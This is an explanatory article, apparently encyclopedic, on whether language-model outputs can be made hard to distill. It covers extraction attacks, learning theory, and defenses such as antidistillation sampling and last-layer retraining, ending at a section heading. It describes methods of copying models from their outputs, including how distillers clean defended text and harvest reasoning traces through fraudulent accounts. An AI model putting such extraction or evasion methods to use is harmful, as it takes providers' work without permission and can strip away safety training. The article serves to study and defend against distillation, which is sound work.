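# Whether Useful Model Outputs Can Be Made Hard to Distill

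## Distillation from outputs and what would count as hard

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own models, usually to get a smaller one that costs less to run. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, a commentary on the policy debate, describes the practice as an industry standard.

The procedure works just as well when the teacher belongs to another company. A customer who buys answers from a language model can store them and train on them. The motive, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), is that a competitor can acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently. Providers generally forbid this in their terms of service. Since 2025, researchers have also looked for ways to change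 the text so that it stays useful to paying customers but makes poor training material. They disagree about whether this is possible.

Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, say in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory, that six Chinese developers have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024. By September 2026 the agencies were advising American companies to alter their models' responses to suspected distillers, an idea that came from research.

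### How a student learns from text

A distiller is anyone who collects a teacher model's outputs to train a student model, with or without permission. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps. The distiller assembles a set of prompts, records the teacher's response to each, and fine-tunes the student on the resulting pairs. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model.

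In one such pair, adapted from *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), the prompt is to work out how far Jack drives in nine years if he drives 37,000 miles every four months. The teacher's response is that a year contains three four-month periods, so Jack drives 37,000 × 3 = 111,000 miles a year and 111,000 × 9 = 999,000 miles in nine years. Academic experiments typically use several thousand such pairs.

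During fine-tuning the student works through the teacher's response one token at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a loss, a number that is large when the student found the teacher's text surprising:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

In this formula, *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of the teacher's response, *θ* is the student's adjustable weights, and *p* is the probability the student assigns to the token the teacher wrote. Suppose the response has reached "37,000 × 3 =" and the next number, 111,000, is a single token. If the student assigns it a probability of 0.2, that position adds about 1.6 to the loss, and at 0.9 it adds about 0.1. The program adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss across all the pairs.

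At every position, the student sees the teacher's preceding text rather than its own. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) uses the standard term for this, teacher forcing. An early mistake by the student therefore doesn't spoil the rest of the example, and the student can learn from every token of the response. Computing the formula requires only a prompt and the teacher's response, which every paying customer has, and no information about the teacher's weights or internal workings.

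### Probabilities, text and reasoning

The method originally relied on more than text. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained small networks to match the probabilities that a large network assigned to every possible answer. They argued that the probabilities of wrong answers carry information. A good image classifier gives a photograph of a BMW a very small probability of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of being a carrot, and a student trained on both probabilities learns something about how the teacher generalizes.

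Hinton, Vinyals and Dean tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors. A small network, the student, made 146 errors when trained in the ordinary way and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's probabilities. They then removed every image of a 3 from the student's training material. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognized 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities that the teacher assigned to "3" for images of other digits.

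A language model has such a distribution at every position, covering its whole vocabulary. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wrote down the corresponding loss for machine translation, in which the student matches the teacher's probability for each possible next word:

$$L_{\text{word}} = -\sum_{t}\sum_{k} q(y_t = k \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log p_\theta(y_t = k \mid x, y_{<t})$$

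The new symbol *q* is the teacher's probability for word *k*. If the student sees only the word that the teacher wrote, *q* is 1 for that word and 0 for the others, and the expression reduces to the loss given earlier. In one of their translation tasks, the single text they kept accounted for about 1.3 percent of the teacher's probability over all possible translations. Students trained on the teacher's text alone still did better than students trained on word-by-word probabilities in English to German, and about as well in Thai to English. Withholding probabilities makes each example less informative, but on this evidence it does not prevent distillation.

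Libon and colleagues report that early commercial interfaces widely exposed token probabilities, but that few deployed models still do because of the risk of extraction. The word "distillation" has broadened accordingly. Sokhansanj (2026) observes in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that it once usually meant training on probability distributions and now also covers training on pairs of prompts and outputs, or on reasoning traces where a distiller can get them.

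A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. It makes better training material than the answer alone because it breaks the solution into steps small enough for the student to imitate. Given only the number 999,000, the student would have to infer that the problem calls for two multiplications, and which ones. A student that has learned to write such steps can also use them on new problems.

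Allouah and colleagues measured the difference on school arithmetic problems, using a student model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The student solved 0.76 percent of the problems before training and 3.43 percent after training on questions and answers only. Training on traces from three commercial models raised this to between 52 and 55 percent. The gap was much narrower on harder competition problems, where the student solved 11 percent after training on answers only and 12 to 16 percent after training on traces.

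The advantage also depends on the kind of task. When Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, stripped the reasoning from a teacher's responses, the student's mathematics score fell from 67.8 to 31.4 percent, while its programming score rose slightly, from 91.5 to 93.9 percent. Jiang argues that a program contains its reasoning, so a student can learn the method by copying the code.

At least for mathematics, the reasoning trace is the part most worth protecting, and the large providers do protect it. Closed models generally return the final answer with a summary of the reasoning, as Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) describe in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls the full internal record "protected reasoning" and warns that anyone who extracts it can more easily reproduce the model's capabilities.

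### Four meanings of "hard"

People who ask whether outputs can be hard to distill may mean any of four things, and they often disagree because they mean different ones.

The strictest standard is impossibility, meaning that no student gains anything from the text, whatever its trainer does. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the best-known defense of this type, comes close to this standard when it first describes its aim as producing text on which training "cannot" improve performance at the task. Its formal requirement is milder, namely that a student do worse than it would have done on the teacher's unaltered text. No experiment could establish the strict version, since it would have to cover every student and every method of training.

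Distillation can also count as hard if it costs more than the distiller's next-best option, such as training a comparable model from scratch. Libon and colleagues recommend this standard and distinguish the query budget, which is the number of calls a distiller can make to the teacher, from the data budget, which is the number of different prompts it has. Good prompts are expensive to produce in quantity, whereas a distiller can resend an old one for the price of a call. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence of a reduction of around 90 to 99 percent in the data that distillers harvest. If a distiller's spending stayed the same, each example would cost it ten to a hundred times as much. Whether that is prohibitive depends on what the alternative costs, and the figure does not by itself show how much weaker the resulting models are.

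Most laboratory work uses a third, weaker standard. The distiller still gets its data and trains its student, but the student ends up less capable than it would have been without the defense. The American agencies mean something similar by attenuating the payoffs of a campaign. A defense can meet this standard and still leave the distiller better off than if it had never collected the data.

Finally, distillation may be hard to do unnoticed. The text remains just as useful for training, but the provider can spot the accounts that collect it, or can test a finished model for a watermark, a statistical pattern placed in text that lets someone check its origin later. Jiang distinguishes detecting distillation from preventing it. Detection doesn't reduce quality for honest customers, but it protects the provider only to the extent that the provider can act on what it finds.

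A defense can easily meet one of these standards and fail another. Training a strong student on defended text refutes a claim that distillation is impossible, but it shows little about how much distillation costs unless the experiment also counts the queries. Similarly, a provider that catches most distillers has not shown that its text is poor training data.

### How researchers compare defenses

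Experiments on altered text mostly use mathematics problems because a program can check the answers. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. MATH contains harder competition problems, and many papers test on a 500-problem subset called MATH-500. Both are still used, for example in *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), although they are easy for current commercial models. In several of the main studies, the teacher is an open model with 7 billion parameters and the student has 3 billion. Applying the results to a rival copying a frontier system therefore requires some extrapolation.

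Researchers usually plot the results on two axes. One shows utility, or how well the defended output still serves an honest user, normally measured as the teacher's accuracy. The other shows leakage, or the capability a student gains from the output, measured as the student's accuracy after training. A defense typically has a strength setting, and running it at several settings produces a curve. The provider wants high teacher accuracy and low student accuracy.

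Two reference lines help in reading the plot. The first is the student's score before distillation, since a distiller whose student falls below it would do better to discard the data. The second is the curve for a crude defense anybody could apply: raising the teacher's sampling temperature so that it picks improbable words more often. Savani and colleagues found that this pushed the student below its starting score only once the teacher's own accuracy had dropped to 20 percent. Making a teacher worse will eventually harm its students, so a defense is interesting only if it harms the student more than raising the temperature does, for the same loss in teacher accuracy.

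However, accuracy measures only part of a response's usefulness. A response that gives the right number after half a page of repeated words is less useful, but the plot would still count it as fully correct.

An invented case shows the arithmetic. Before training, a student answers 30 percent of the test questions correctly. After training on the teacher's ordinary text it scores 57, and after training on defended text it scores 34. Distillation was worth 27 points, and the defense took away 23 of them:

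$$\frac{57 - 34}{57 - 30} = \frac{23}{27} \approx 85\%$$

Suppose the same defense lowers the teacher's accuracy from 87 to 82 percent. The teacher loses 5 points, or just under 6 percent of its original accuracy. Customers may consider the loss larger, because they now get 18 wrong answers in a hundred instead of 13, an increase of more than a third.

The 85 percent figure depends heavily on the student's starting score. If the student had started at 1 percent and the other two scores were unchanged, the defense would have removed only about 41 percent of the gain. Jiang leaves out the starting score and divides the defended student's score by the undefended student's. Here that gives 34/57, or 0.60, so the defense seems to have removed only 40 percent of the undefended student's score. Starting scores are also hard to measure, because an untrained model may be able to do the arithmetic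 but fail to give its answer in the form the test expects.

So far the student has been passive, training on the collected outputs unchanged. An adaptive student is one whose trainer responds to the defense. The trainer might delete garbled passages, discard wrong answers, or give more weight to the examples that help most. Javaheri and colleagues also include further training after distillation. Libon and colleagues found that almost all published evaluations of altered outputs assumed a distiller who sends each prompt once and doesn't clean the responses.

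If an adaptive student in the invented case scored 52, the defense would have removed 5 of the 27 points, or 19 percent, and the teacher's customers would still get 18 wrong answers in a hundred. Apart from the starting score of 30, these numbers are close to Allouah and colleagues' GSM8K results for antidistillation sampling, the defense that Savani and colleagues proposed.

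## The view that text which teaches a person also trains a model

Some people hold that no provider can make useful text hard to distill, because a paying customer and a student model need the same things from it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A response is useful to a customer only if it is correct and the customer can understand it.
2. Developers train language models on correct, understandable text, and the training program needs nothing from the teacher except the prompt and the response.
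3. A customer who receives a response can keep it.
4. Therefore, any useful response is usable training data.

On this view, a defense against distillation works only to the extent that it makes the product worse. Honest customers and distillers receive the same tokens, so anything the provider removes for one it also removes for the other. Strange wording offers little protection, because anyone who can follow a passage can also restate it plainly, and a distiller can pay a person or run a model to do so.

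"Usable" here means only that a student trained on enough such responses will gain something, however many responses that takes and whatever they cost.

### From prediction services to chatbots

The argument is older than commercial language models. In 2016, companies such as Amazon and BigML hosted small statistical models and charged for each prediction. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how a customer could copy such a model. For a logistic regression with *d* inputs, the service returned a probability *p* that satisfies

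$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$$

The customer chooses the inputs *x* and sees *p*, so the only unknowns are the *d* weights in *w* and the constant *β*. In general, *d* + 1 queries give enough equations to solve for them. The researchers trained a ten-class version for handwritten digits on Amazon's service, then copied it with 650 queries at a cost of seven cents. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

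Tramèr and colleagues described extraction as a type of learning in which the target model supplies labels without error. They also noted that any defense must keep the service's outputs useful to legitimate applications. The obvious defense was to return only the predicted category, without the probability. Extraction still worked against this defense, but it took up to 100 times as many queries.

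In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) linked extraction to active learning, in which the learner chooses its own questions. They observed that any algorithm that learns by making up questions is also an extraction attack with the same number of queries, because an attacker can run the algorithm and send its questions to the service.

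Choosing the questions can greatly reduce the number of examples needed to copy a model. If a model answers "no" below some point on a line and "yes" above it, locating that point to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 random examples, but only about ten well-chosen ones, since each can halve the remaining interval. Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed nine cents' worth of Amazon queries to extract most linear classifiers. When the service gave wrong answers at a small constant rate, the price rose to $3.65. They concluded that a defender might have to sacrifice accuracy to prevent extraction.

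In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) came closer to claiming that defense is impossible. They wrote that a provider can do little against an attacker with unlimited queries, who could try every possible input. They added that no defense can stop an attacker who knows which inputs matter to honest customers without spoiling the answers to those inputs.

The idea became more widely known in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and OpenAI complained that DeepSeek might have trained on outputs from OpenAI's models.

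In *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that text written by a model can be good training material because it can contain data the new model's developer cannot get any other way, and can reflect computation done by the older model or its tools.

Allouah and colleagues open their 2026 paper with a version of this view for language models. Any interface that reveals capabilities, whether through answers, reasoning, tool use, corrections or feedback, can in principle supply a dataset for imitation. However, they treat this as a trade-off and propose a defense. They conclude that strong distillation "remains difficult to stop", which is a weaker claim than that it can't be stopped.

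### A teacher's answers as labeled examples

The argument has a mathematical form in learning theory, where a labeled example is an input paired with the right output. A distiller treats the teacher model's output as the right one. The mathematics is the same whether the labels come from hired annotators or a competitor's model.

Let *H* be the set of functions that the student might learn, and assume it includes the teacher's function. The student receives *m* random prompts with the teacher's answers and picks any function in *H* that agrees with all of them. The distiller wants a probability of at least 1 − *δ* that the chosen function disagrees with the teacher on at most a fraction *ε* of new prompts.

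A function that disagrees more often than that will match the teacher on a single random example with probability at most 1 − *ε*, and on all *m* examples with probability at most (1 − *ε*)^*m*, which is no more than *e*^(−*εm*). Since *H* contains at most |*H*| such functions, the chance that any of them passes every example is at most |*H*|*e*^(−*εm*). Requiring this to be no larger than *δ* gives

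$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Suppose that 1,000 yes-or-no choices are enough to specify the teacher, so that |*H*| = 2^1000, and that the distiller will accept 5 percent disagreement and a 1 percent risk of failure. Then

$$m \ge \frac{693.15 + 4.61}{0.05} \approx 13{,}955$$

The number of candidate functions has 302 digits, yet about 14,000 examples are enough, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Doubling the teacher's description to 2,000 choices roughly doubles the number of examples. Reducing the risk of failure from 1 percent to 0.01 percent requires only 92 more examples.

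Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, prove a bound of the same form, with a constant twice as large, for models that write one token at a time. The bound holds for text of any length, even if the student sees only the last token, because 2^1000 different text generators can produce at most 2^1000 different mappings from prompts to final answers.

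The formula is much less informative about real language models. A student with 3 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each has up to 2^(48 billion) possible settings, for which the formula requires about 665 billion examples. Real distillers succeed with thousands, because they start from a model already trained on the language and much of the subject. The formula's number is sufficient under its assumptions, but a distiller may need far fewer examples. One assumption is that the student can compute the teacher's function, which a much smaller model may be unable to do.

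The derivation also leaves out the computation needed to find a function that agrees with the examples. No computer could check 2^1000 candidates one by one. Training instead adjusts the weights a little at a time, and the derivation doesn't guarantee that this will find a good function.

### How much a single answer gives away

The usefulness of an answer does not determine how many answers a student model needs. A bank that screens payments for fraud may want only a yes or no for each one. Such an answer carries at most one bit of information, so a student would need at least 1,000 answers to identify one teacher among 2^1000, even with perfectly chosen questions.

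A worked solution carries far more information than a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a solution is 300 tokens long and the student model, before training, gives each token a probability of 0.7. Each token then carries −log₂ 0.7, or about 0.51 bits, and the whole solution carries about 154 bits. Seven such solutions contain more bits than 1,000 yes-or-no answers. Some of those bits reflect only the teacher's choice of words, so the figure overstates what the student learns about the method.

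Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, compare the two situations to learning mathematics from a master, where one pupil sees only the finished results and another also sees the false starts. In their model, the number of examples a student needs when shown only final answers can grow with the length of the reasoning, at almost any rate up to direct proportion. If the student sees every step, the number does not depend on the length. These results cover sets of functions too large for the counting argument above.

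The steps can also reduce the computation a student needs to learn. Joshi and colleagues studied a simple generator that repeatedly applies a weighted vote to the most recent bits of its own output. A student that sees every step can learn the generator efficiently with linear programming, a standard optimization method. If a common cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient algorithm can learn it from final answers alone.

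Supporters of the argument can reply that the distiller will simply buy more answers, and early attacks give this reply some support. Using only category labels, Tramèr and colleagues made copies of small neural networks that agreed with the originals about 99 percent of the time, with an average of 108,200 queries per model. But they were unsure whether an attacker who needed even more queries would save money over paying for the service honestly.

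Shafran and colleagues made a similar comparison for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small labeled pictures. Commercial labeling of the whole set would cost $2,000 to $2,400. An attack that generates its own pictures and sends 20 million queries is cheaper only if each answer costs less than $0.00012. An attacker who already has 3,000 suitable pictures would break even at up to 80 cents per answer. They argue that in many cases the target model serves only as a labeling service, and that other labeling services may be cheaper.

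They also describe how a provider could raise the number of queries an attacker needs without changing any answer that honest customers see. Two queries are enough to recover a classifier whose boundary is a straight line through the origin. If the provider answers according to a different line on each side of the range that customers use, an attacker who doesn't know that range needs at least six queries. With two extra lines on each side, the attacker needs ten.

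This protection disappears once the distiller asks the same questions as honest customers. For a language model that is often easy, since school mathematics and programming problems are widely available. The argument is therefore strongest when the distiller knows which questions matter and the answers are long. When the answers are short or good questions are scarce, training on them may still be possible but take too many resources to be worthwhile.

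### Useful answers that teach almost nothing

Some useful answers give a student model almost nothing to generalize from. A customer who asks for the prime factors of 8,051 can use the reply, 83 × 97, and check it by multiplying. For a number with several hundred digits, the reply could be valuable. A distiller might collect a million such replies, but it could have made them itself by multiplying pairs of primes. If training on these examples were enough to teach a model to factor, factoring would not be a hard problem, because anyone can generate them.

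*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) builds proofs on this idea. It considers an eavesdropper on a public-key system, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret can decrypt it. The eavesdropper can encrypt as many messages as she likes, and each encrypted message paired with its original is a correct example of decryption. If she could learn efficiently from such examples, she could read other people's messages. The system is therefore secure only if nobody can efficiently learn the decryption function from correct examples.

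They then showed that much simpler functions can be just as hard to learn. If inverting the RSA encryption function or factoring a certain class of integers is intractable, then no efficient algorithm can learn every function in certain basic families. These families include short true-or-false formulas and threshold circuits with few layers, which resemble simplified neural networks. This holds even if the algorithm only has to do slightly better than guessing.

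*When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, by Angluin and Kharitonov, extended the result to learners that can ask about any input they choose. Every such learning algorithm is still an extraction attack, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues observed, but under the same assumptions no efficient algorithm exists for these families.

Pseudorandom functions show that having enough information to learn a function does not always make learning it feasible. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key to turn inputs into outputs that look random to anyone who lacks the key and has limited computing power. A service could use one to issue login codes, which are useful to the people who receive them. A 1,000-bit key allows at most 2^1000 candidate functions, so by the earlier calculation, about 13,955 examples contain enough information to identify a function that agrees with the real one 95 percent of the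 time. But if the real function is secure, no feasible computation will find such a function from those examples.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that separates these cases. Epiplexity is the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, as opposed to content the observer can only treat as random. The area between a model's training loss curve and its final loss gives a rough estimate. This area is large for ordinary text because the loss falls gradually as the model learns patterns. It is small for a file of random keys and hashes, which has almost no patterns to learn, even though the file may be indispensable to its owner.

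Database lookups are a more ordinary case. Suppose a model can consult a company's private records and a customer asks when a parcel will arrive. The reply reveals only one record. If there are a million unrelated records, a distiller who asks about 10,000 of them obtains 1 percent of the database and can't answer questions about the rest, because the student can't infer records it wasn't shown. Gwern uses a similar case to make the opposite point, that a text drawn from a private database may be the only place where anyone else ever sees that material. Both points are correct, since the student can still memorize the records it was shown.

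These cases refute the claim that *every* useful output teaches a student how to produce more like it. The best reply from people who hold this view is that such cases have little to do with what customers want from a language model, which is mostly explanations, programs and advice. If the teacher writes out how it found the factors of 8,051, the text does teach a method, even if the method is too slow for very large numbers.

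A provider also can't prevent distillation just by hiding the computation. Gwern gives the example of chess games played by Stockfish, a program that searches through huge numbers of possible continuations. The game records show only the moves, yet a language model trained on many of them can learn to play fast chess fairly well without searching, because good chess moves follow patterns that a model can approximate. Cryptographers, by contrast, design their functions so that outsiders can't find such patterns.

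### Choosing among correct responses

A prompt usually has many correct responses, and nothing in the argument implies that they are equally good training material. In the earlier problem about Jack's driving, the teacher could reach the same total without calculating the yearly distance, by dividing the 108 months into 27 four-month periods and multiplying 27 by 37,000. A provider could generate several versions and send the one a student would learn least from.

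The learning theory above doesn't cover this possibility, because it assumes that each prompt has a single right output. Hanneke and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they give the example of a theorem with several valid proofs and suggest that a more realistic version of the theory would accept any of them. A defense would exploit the provider's freedom to choose among acceptable responses.

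Two proposals aim to keep outputs useful to readers while making them harder to distill. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the teacher model's reasoning trace but leaves the final answer unchanged, and requires the new trace to stay close enough to the original that a human reader loses little. *Antidistillation is Cheap* has the teacher solve the problem correctly in a style that makes poor training material. In one such style, the teacher first analyzes an unrelated topic, such as cooking or the weather, dismisses it as irrelevant, and then solves the problem.

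An opening paragraph about cooking might plausibly hurt a student model more than a human reader. A person can skip it, but the usual training program computes a loss on every token, so a passive student also learns to begin mathematics problems with a paragraph about cooking. Premises 1 and 2 treat "understandable to a person" and "good for training" as the same property, but text like this can be understandable to a person and still be bad for training.

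Supporters of the argument have two replies. First, the digression also wastes the customer's time, so the response is less useful even though its answer is still correct. Second, a distiller can delete the digression. If a person can tell where the real solution begins, a language model probably can too, and what remains is an ordinary worked solution.

The second reply is convincing for digressions but less so for changes that run through the whole solution. To restore a missing or obscured step, the distiller needs a person or model that understands the problem well enough to supply it. A distiller who already has a cheap model that can do this has less need of the teacher. Experiments are needed to measure how well cleaning works and how much it costs.

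The view holds as a strong presumption about explanatory text. If a response explains how to reach its answer in words a customer can follow, and the distiller can ask the same questions as honest customers, the provider should expect a student model to benefit from training on it. A provider that claims that its own altered text is an exception has to show this by testing it on student models whose trainers know about the defense and try to get around it. The presumption is much weaker for a bare verdict or a database entry, and it fails for a login code.

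## The view that text can stay readable and lose its training value

Researchers who propose altering a model's outputs agree that a useful response must be correct and readable, but they think such a response can still be poor training data. A person reads for meaning, so it doesn't matter to them whether "so" or "thus" follows "a year contains three four-month periods". But fine-tuning a student model on "so" changes its weights differently than fine-tuning it on "thus", and one change may improve its arithmetic slightly more than the other.

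A long response contains many such choices. If 50 positions each allowed two acceptable words, the provider could choose from 2^50 versions, or about a quadrillion. The provider could search these for a version that trains badly, though the number alone doesn't show that one exists.

The idea has a precedent in data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in someone else's training set to damage the resulting model. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) treats antidistillation as a generalization of data poisoning. Poisoners usually have to keep each altered example close to a legitimate one to avoid notice. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, point out that a provider has a harder task in some ways because it must alter each response as the query arrives, without seeing the rest of the distiller's dataset,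 and keep every response useful. But a page of reasoning offers far more places to make a change than the category labels that poisoners often tamper with.

### Commercial and safety motives

Zico Kolter, who developed antidistillation sampling with Savani and colleagues, gave two motives for it in an April 2025 talk at FAR.AI, an AI safety organization. Companies want to sell access to closed models without competing against open copies that are just as good. Kolter also thinks it can be safer if the most capable models are available only through their developers for a while, because people then have time to understand what the models can do.

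The commercial worry has grown since then. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

Savani and colleagues add that a student often doesn't inherit its teacher's safety training, so a copy may produce harmful content the original would refuse to write. They also note that the threat of distillation encourages providers to hide token probabilities and cut reasoning traces short. If a provider could publish traces that were useless for training, it would have less reason to hide them from customers.

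Few supporters promise to prevent distillation altogether. Kolter told the FAR.AI audience that a distiller could surely get around the method by filtering the text, and described the work as an initial exploration. In *Antidistillation is Cheap*, Ngo and Chattopadhyay call their defense a deterrent that makes it more expensive to extract and clean outputs.

### How antidistillation sampling picks a token

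A language model normally draws each token at random from its probability distribution. In antidistillation sampling, the teacher's choice of token also depends on how much each candidate would harm a student trained on it.

The provider can't know which student the distiller will use, so it chooses a small model as a proxy student. It also needs a downstream loss, *ℓ*, which measures how badly the proxy performs the task the provider wants to protect. This could be the proxy's loss on a large set of worked mathematics problems.

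Suppose the proxy, with weights *θ*, takes one training step on the candidate token *x*. Its weights move along the gradient of log *p*(*x*), which is the direction that raises the token's log-probability fastest. If *η* is the size of the step, the harm is the resulting change in the downstream loss:

$$\Delta(x) = \ell\big(\theta + \eta \nabla \log p_\theta(x)\big) - \ell(\theta)$$

A positive value means that training on *x* makes the proxy worse. For a very small step, the harm per unit of step size is an inner product of two gradients:

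$$\lim_{\eta \to 0} \frac{\Delta(x)}{\eta} = \big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta),\ \nabla \log p_\theta(x) \big\rangle$$

The inner product of two lists of numbers is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Here it is positive when the change that makes *x* more probable also tends to increase the downstream loss.

Computing this directly would require a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, at every position in the response. Savani and colleagues avoid this by using the symmetry of the inner product. The rate at which the loss changes when the weights move to favor *x* equals the rate at which log *p*(*x*) changes when the weights move to increase the loss, and the second rate takes little compute to estimate.

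The provider computes the loss gradient, *g* = ∇*ℓ*(*θ*), once in advance. It then makes two copies of the proxy, one nudged by a small amount *ε* in the direction that increases the loss and the other nudged the opposite way. The score for a token is the difference between its log-probabilities under the two copies:

$$\hat{\Delta}(x) = \frac{\log p_{\theta + \varepsilon g}(x) - \log p_{\theta - \varepsilon g}(x)}{2\varepsilon}$$

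Running a model once gives the probability of every possible next token, so two runs of the proxy are enough to score the whole vocabulary. A token scores high if the slightly worse copy of the proxy gives it a higher probability than the slightly better copy does. Savani and colleagues set *ε* to 0.01. Rounding errors would obscure the effect of a much smaller value, and a much larger one would make the approximation inaccurate.

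The teacher then draws the next token with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(\frac{\log p_T(x)}{\tau} + \lambda \hat{\Delta}(x)\right)$$

where *p*_T is the teacher's own probability, *τ* is the temperature and *λ* is the strength of the defense. At *λ* = 0 the teacher samples in the ordinary way.

This invented example uses the problem about Jack's driving again. The teacher has generated "A year contains three four-month periods," and has three candidates for the next token. The temperature is 1 and *ε* is 0.01.

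| Token | Teacher's probability | Worse proxy | Better proxy | Score | Final probability, *λ* = 0.1 | Final probability, *λ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.52 | −2.97 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| thus | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 2.22 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| beverage | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 11.16 | 0.06 | 0.33 |

The score for "thus" is (ln 0.46 − ln 0.44) / 0.02, or 2.22. At *λ* = 0.1, the teacher multiplies its original probability of 0.48 by *e*^0.222, or about 1.25, which gives 0.60. Rescaling the three probabilities to add up to 1 lowers this to 0.58.

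At this setting the defense mostly replaces one sensible word with another, as its supporters intend. At *λ* = 0.3, the teacher writes "beverage" a third of the time. The score ignores whether a token makes sense, so only the teacher's low probability for "beverage" limits how often the word appears, and a larger *λ* gives that probability less influence.

The derivation covers one training step on one token. Real fine-tuning takes many steps over whole responses, so small harms may add up or cancel out, and the real student may not react as the proxy does. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the method works.

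### The original experiments

Savani and colleagues used different models as teacher, proxy and student so that the result wouldn't depend on guessing which model the distiller would use. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, an open reasoning model, and the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B. The student, Llama-3.2-3B, came from a different model family. They tested on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.

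On MMLU, the teacher scored 72 percent, and a student trained on its ordinary text scored up to 52 percent. When the researchers raised the temperature enough to reduce the teacher's accuracy by 4 percent, the student still scored about 52. Antidistillation sampling reduced the student's score to as little as 40 percent, with the same loss in teacher accuracy.

Kolter reported that the student's score on GSM8K fell from 62 to about 45 percent when the teacher's accuracy was 80 percent. When the teacher's accuracy was 70 percent, the student did no better than it had before training on the teacher's text. Raising the temperature had the same effect only when it lowered the teacher's accuracy to 20 percent.

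At least for a passive student, these results support the central claim of this view, that two equally accurate sets of responses can differ greatly in their value as training data. However, complete protection lowered the teacher's accuracy to 70 percent on grade-school problems, and Kolter said that nobody would want to accept such a loss in practice.

The accuracy figures may also make the text that customers would see look better than it is. After each response, the researchers added a "Final Answer" heading, let the model write up to 32 more tokens, and graded the text after the heading. This makes grading more consistent, but it can credit the teacher with an answer that the response itself never clearly reached.

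The published samples become less readable as *λ* increases. With the teacher at 82 percent, a solution about a girl saving for a wallet reads normally except for a slip, "1000 minus 95", which the model corrects at once, and a closing sentence that calls her "Stingy Betty". At about 71 percent, a solution about a painter's sales begins by repeating the word "fiber". It then includes an apology for handling only XML-RPC requests, a way for programs to call each other, before reaching the correct answer. At 28 percent, much of the response consists of English and Chinese fragments. The samples that a customer might accept therefore come from lower values of *λ*, where the student still learns something.

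### Retraining the last layer

Antidistillation sampling needs the proxy every time the teacher writes a token. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, use proxies only while preparing the defense. They retrain the teacher's final layer, which turns its internal calculations into token probabilities, and leave the other layers alone. The training rewards the teacher for giving correct answers and for assigning probabilities that differ from those of a proxy student. Written as a loss to minimize, the objective is

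$$L = L_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_{\text{proxy}})$$

where *L*_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Li and colleagues apply the second term only to the reasoning, so that it doesn't push the final answer away from the correct one.

In one test, 100 training steps on GSM8K raised the DeepSeek teacher's accuracy by 1.5 points on GSM8K and 0.8 on MATH, and lowered it by 2.4 points on ARC, a set of school science questions. A 1-billion-parameter Llama student's scores fell by 12.9 points on GSM8K and 20.8 on MATH. Li and colleagues describe the baseline for the student's scores in one place as a student trained on the undefended teacher's text, and in another as the student before any distillation. Only the second baseline would mean that distillation left the student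 worse than before.

The useful range of the strength setting, *λ*, is also narrow. Reducing it to a third of its default gave only modest protection, while roughly tripling it brought both the teacher's and the student's performance close to zero.

### Rewriting the trace afterwards

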